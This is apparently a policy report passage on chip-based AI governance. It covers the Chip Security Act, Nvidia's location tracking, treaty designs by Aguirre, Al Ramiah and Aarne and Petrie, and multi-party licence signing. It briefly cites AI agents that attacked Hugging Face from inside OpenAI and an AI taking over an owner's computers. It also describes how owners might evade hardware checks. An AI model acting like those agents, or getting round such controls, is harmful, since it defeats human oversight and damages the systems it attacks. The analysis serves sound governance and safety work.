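The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The action record in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Both parties supported the bill. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the aim was to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military.

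By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval on 3 December. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed the package by 4 December. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill was likely to become law.

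Support had grown in November because of a scandal about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules.

Two other measures in the package concern China's access to chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and make it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips over the internet.

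That last bill is more relevant to agents, because someone can run an agent on a chip rented in another country without owning one. But the bill would regulate who rents the chip, so an American customer could still run any agent on it.

### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking software

Nvidia resisted mandatory tracking for more than a year. In 2025 it told congressional staff that locating chips would require entirely new technology, that owners could easily fake the result, and that tracking would create security holes. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays this account, which former staff members gave to Semafor. In March 2026 a trade association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

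The company seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in technical talks that they could do it. They never put this in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s.

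In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips across several data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

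This makes it hard to claim that tracking is impossible. But it doesn't show how well the software would work if an owner tried to deceive it. The policy also applies only to some of Nvidia's known customers, and a smuggler may buy chips from somebody else. Nvidia could also drop the requirement unless a law required it to continue.

Nvidia's objection to off-switches is stronger than its objection to location checks. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers". A location check gives an attacker information about a chip, but an off-switch could let the attacker stop that chip and every other chip of the same design.

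Congress may have to consider that objection next year. Foster originally wanted chips that would not start without a valid export licence (Reuters, 2025). The current bill has no such requirement, so the government could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but could not disable it. Foster now plans a separate bill that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence. His party won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which may help him. Even so, his licences would depend on export rules and would not distinguish a chip that runs agents from one that translates documents.

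### China's suspicions

China has already objected to controls that American officials might hide in chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the export rules of the time. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists the Chinese government among the opponents of location checks, and raises the possibility that foreign governments that distrust tracked chips would turn away from American technology.

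Beijing has a commercial reason to encourage that distrust, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But its worry about off-switches is reasonable whatever its motives. The United States would probably not let its hospitals and banks depend on chips that needed monthly permission from Beijing, and a treaty would have to address that worry for both countries.

### Aguirre's four stages

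Aguirre's plan would begin at home. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, he describes how an American limit could become an international one:

1. **Pause.** The American government asks companies that operate in the United States or use American chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
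2. **National oversight.** Within about a year, companies register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers add controls to their hardware. A cluster faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote licensing authority, which also receives data on its work.
3. **International agreement.** The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members adopt controls at least as strict as the American ones, and chip owners report their computation to the agency as well as to their own government. Members restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stay out.
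4. **Direct reporting.** Chips send their totals straight to the agency. The agency and its members agree on limits, which become law in each member country, and can tighten them later or relax them if somebody proves that this is safe.

The Chip Security Act resembles a small part of the second stage. But Aguirre would restrict American companies first and then ask others to follow, while Congress would track chips abroad and exempt those at home. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask why they should accept checks that American data centres do not face.

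The move from the third stage to the fourth matters most for trust. In the third stage, a company could report a false total, perhaps with its government's help. In the fourth, it would have to tamper with the chips or with the software that reads their counters, which is harder. Still, equipment costing less than $1,000 was enough to defeat attestation on ordinary servers in 2025.

Even perfect reports would reveal little about agents, because agents need too little computation to stand out. Aguirre's four stages would extend the limits on computation internationally but would leave out the duties that depend on autonomy.

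### Treaty designs compared

Two other papers describe in more detail how an agreement could work. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Global Compute Pause Button, meant to halt dangerous training runs. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how flexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a second processor, could serve countries that don't trust one another.

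| | Aguirre | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Aarne and Petrie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The United States at first, then an international agency with its members | A national regulator or a treaty body, which sets limits and issues licences | An international body for the hardware standard, and a group of approvers for changes to the chips' rules |
| Who takes part | Chipmaking countries first, then others, with export controls on those that stay out | Potentially one country at first, with a worldwide system as the aim | Possibly rival blocs, each supplying parts of the design |
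| How cheating comes to light | Owners' reports, later direct reports from chips | Registers of chips, checks on cloud customers, and audits of computing records | Random inspections, supervision of factories, cameras and intelligence agencies |

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to income tax. A government writes the tax code, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for evasion. Similarly, an authority would set a limit on computation, the chips would enforce it, and inspectors would check the records. They want all three steps because, without audits, people could evade the limit by splitting a large training run into small ones that each stay below it.

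They also propose model locking, which comes closer to controlling what happens after training. Chips would encrypt a new model's weights, and nobody could run the model outside approved machines until an oversight body released the decryption key. Several parties might have to release the key together. This could keep a dangerous model off the open internet, but Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that it would not stop the developer from using the model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so model locking would probably not have stopped them.

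Aarne and Petrie put more effort into making rivals trust the hardware itself. They worry that a country could hide a weakness in a design, and they cite as precedents two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which people have suspected the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening.

The simplest remedy is for countries to review an open design together and make the engineers justify every choice. If that isn't enough, two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also make one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the protection from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent, which seems affordable if the protection works.

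They reject a cheaper arrangement in which each bloc builds the guarantee processors for the other's chips. That could work for the enclosure, since each bloc wants to build one that the other can't open. But a bloc that built the other's processors could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict the other's chips.

### Catching a country that cheats

A good design is no protection if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors from each bloc present at the factories, send chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and examine about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance that at least one would be among those examined is

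1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

With 10,000 altered chips, enough for a large secret training run, detection would be almost certain, provided the examination always found the alteration. With only 120, enough to run the group that attacked Hugging Face, the chance of detection would be 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie write that breaking a rule on AI development would take many compromised chips, but even a few would allow someone to break a rule on how people use finished models.

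After the sale, inspectors would use an international register of chips to check randomly chosen sites. They would also look there for large clusters without the new hardware. Chips could log when they lost power, and owners would have to explain any gap, since someone might have switched the chip off to tamper with it. Owners would have to send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction.

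National intelligence agencies would look for signs of anything missing from the register, such as unexplained buildings or researchers who suddenly changed their habits. The paper cites Operation Outside the Box, Israel's attack on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, as an example of intelligence supporting nuclear controls. It also shows a risk, because Israel bombed the site before international inspectors had seen it. A chip treaty would need an agreed way to handle accusations, or a suspicion about a secret data centre could lead to an attack on it.

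A country could also leave openly. Aarne and Petrie concede that their system would not stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without the controls. The agreement would then depend on how other members responded, for example by cutting off trade or refusing to renew licences for the departing country's existing chips.

### Who signs the licences

A refusal to renew has the same technical effect whether it comes from one government, the chip's owner or a group of states, but these arrangements distribute power very differently. Engineers can split the authority to sign among n parties and require signatures from at least k of them. Any k parties can then keep a chip running, and n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop it.

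| Who must sign | Refusals that stop a chip | Signers who could keep a forbidden chip running |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 1 | 1 |
| The chip's owner | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two governments | 1 | 2 |
| Any three of five governments | 3 | 3 |
| All five governments | 1 | 5 |

The simplest arrangement gives the key to one government. Foster's bill would presumably make the United States the only authority, because the licences would come from its export controls. A single authority is quick to set up and needs no agreement with other countries. It also gives the US government power over every foreign customer for the life of the chip.

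An owner could hold the key instead. This would protect against thieves, and perhaps against an AI system that had taken over the owner's computers but couldn't reach the key. It would not restrain the owner, who could sign a new licence whenever one was due.

Joint signatures are more promising, but they involve an awkward choice. Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and India each hold a key, and licences last 30 days. After a dispute over an inspection, China refuses to renew licences for American chips.

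If all five signatures are required, American chips begin to shut down. With 12 million chips and renewal dates spread evenly over the month, 400,000 would stop each day, and half would be idle after 15 days. The United States could retaliate by refusing to sign for Chinese chips. An argument over one inspection could close most data centres in both countries within a month, and a government that expected this might secretly keep a stock of chips without the controls.

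If any three signatures are enough to renew chips, China can't block a renewal alone, because the other four governments can still sign. That is sensible if China has no good reason to refuse. But if the United States really has broken the treaty, China needs two other governments to refuse as well. If the European Union and Japan side with the United States instead, the three allies can renew their own chips indefinitely and withhold the signatures China needs for its chips. China would foresee this before signing the treaty and would probably insist on a veto.

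Giving each of the five a veto would be hard to work with, because one refusal could block a decision. If each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal would be 23 per cent. The chance of three or more would be only about 0.1 per cent. But governments act in alliances, so three refusals at once are more likely than that calculation suggests.

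One compromise is to extend the old licences temporarily when the approvers disagree. Aarne and Petrie discuss longer lifetimes for rules in that case, a possible veto, and a permanent basic set of rules as a fallback. A 90-day extension would suit a cap on training, because 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed would complete less than a third of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in that time. It would be far too long for a limit on agents, since the attack on Hugging Face took three days.

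Joint signatures also make licences harder to forge, because a thief would need several governments' keys. An attacker could still disable the licensing authority. If owners could renew only on the day their licence ran out, a ten-day outage would stop a third of the chips on 30-day licences. Early renewal or a short emergency reserve would reduce this risk but also give a dishonest owner more time.

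### Surveillance and control of AI

The same equipment that restrains a developer can help a government watch or coerce people. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the current user of every covered chip abroad. Those records could help find smugglers, but they could also reveal which companies or universities are expanding their work on AI.

Careful design can reduce how much verification reveals. A location check can confirm that a chip is in Singapore without giving its exact address, and enforcing a cap on computation requires only the total used. Aarne and Petrie would place cameras where they could show tampering but reveal nothing about the computation. Their proposal also has intelligence agencies watch other countries' AI researchers, so it would protect the information on the computers better than the researchers' privacy.

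Enforcing a limit on agents while collecting minimal data is much harder, because finding agents means reading prompts, commands or records from customers' own software. Governments could adopt the less intrusive controls and accept that these would miss most agents. If they insisted on finding agents, a treaty meant to limit AI could lead to governments reading what people ask it.

Refusing a licence is also a powerful way for an authority to punish. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention several grounds for refusal, including a chip's move to a prohibited country, a link to a "disallowed actor" and new export rules. The last two could change after someone buys the chip. Without entering the building that houses the chips, a government could use these grounds against a foreign rival or a domestic company that published something it disliked.

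Joint signatures protect one government from another, but they protect citizens much less when the governments agree. Courts would need the power to review refusals under published rules before the chips stopped. CSIS reported that the earlier draft of the Chip Security Act barred features that disable a chip without due process. That is the right idea, but a company with 30-day licences might need a hearing within days.

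Governments might also exempt themselves. If military data centres needed no licence, armed forces would have the strongest agents, while hospitals and universities would have to prove that their systems were passive. A treaty could put military chips under the same rules and limit what inspectors see in military data centres, but defence ministries would probably resist any device that another country had helped to build.

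Open designs would address part of the problem. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, which are open projects for secure chips and software, as models for a guarantee processor. They think an open process could produce safer hardware than a company rushing to release its next chip, because buyers usually can't judge a chip's security. Outsiders could look for backdoors in the design and confirm that the chip reports no more than the treaty allows. They would still need the random examinations to know that the factory had followed the design, and they could not learn from the design whether the people who hold the keys will use them fairly.

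### Where governments stand

The American government's actions on chips are mostly about staying ahead of China. Congress has bills on chips before it, and the Commerce Department announced on 17 November that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies have rented computing power. President Trump, who helped Nvidia's chief executive return to his post in November, has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China. None of these measures would share control of chips with Beijing.

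The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day (The Express Tribune, September 2026).

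A channel for incidents could help after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, especially if the agents crossed a border and the victim suspected a foreign government. The two sides would need separate commitments to limit agents, report computation or let each other inspect their chips.

American allies would also have to take part, because the Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking equipment. Congress now treats them mainly as countries to persuade. The Match Act would begin with negotiations and then extend American controls abroad. Joining would be costly for the Dutch firm ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

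Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned Aarne and Petrie's study of the alternative, but that does not make the study's proposals government policy. The European Union enforces its rules for large models through developers' records rather than controls inside chips.

Of these measures, the location check in the Chip Security Act comes closest to official chip-based verification, but the June text makes the check optional and has no rule on agents or autonomy. If Congress passes the act, officials may gain experience with registers, audits and signed location reports that a later agreement could use, but they would gain none in deciding whether a system is a tool.
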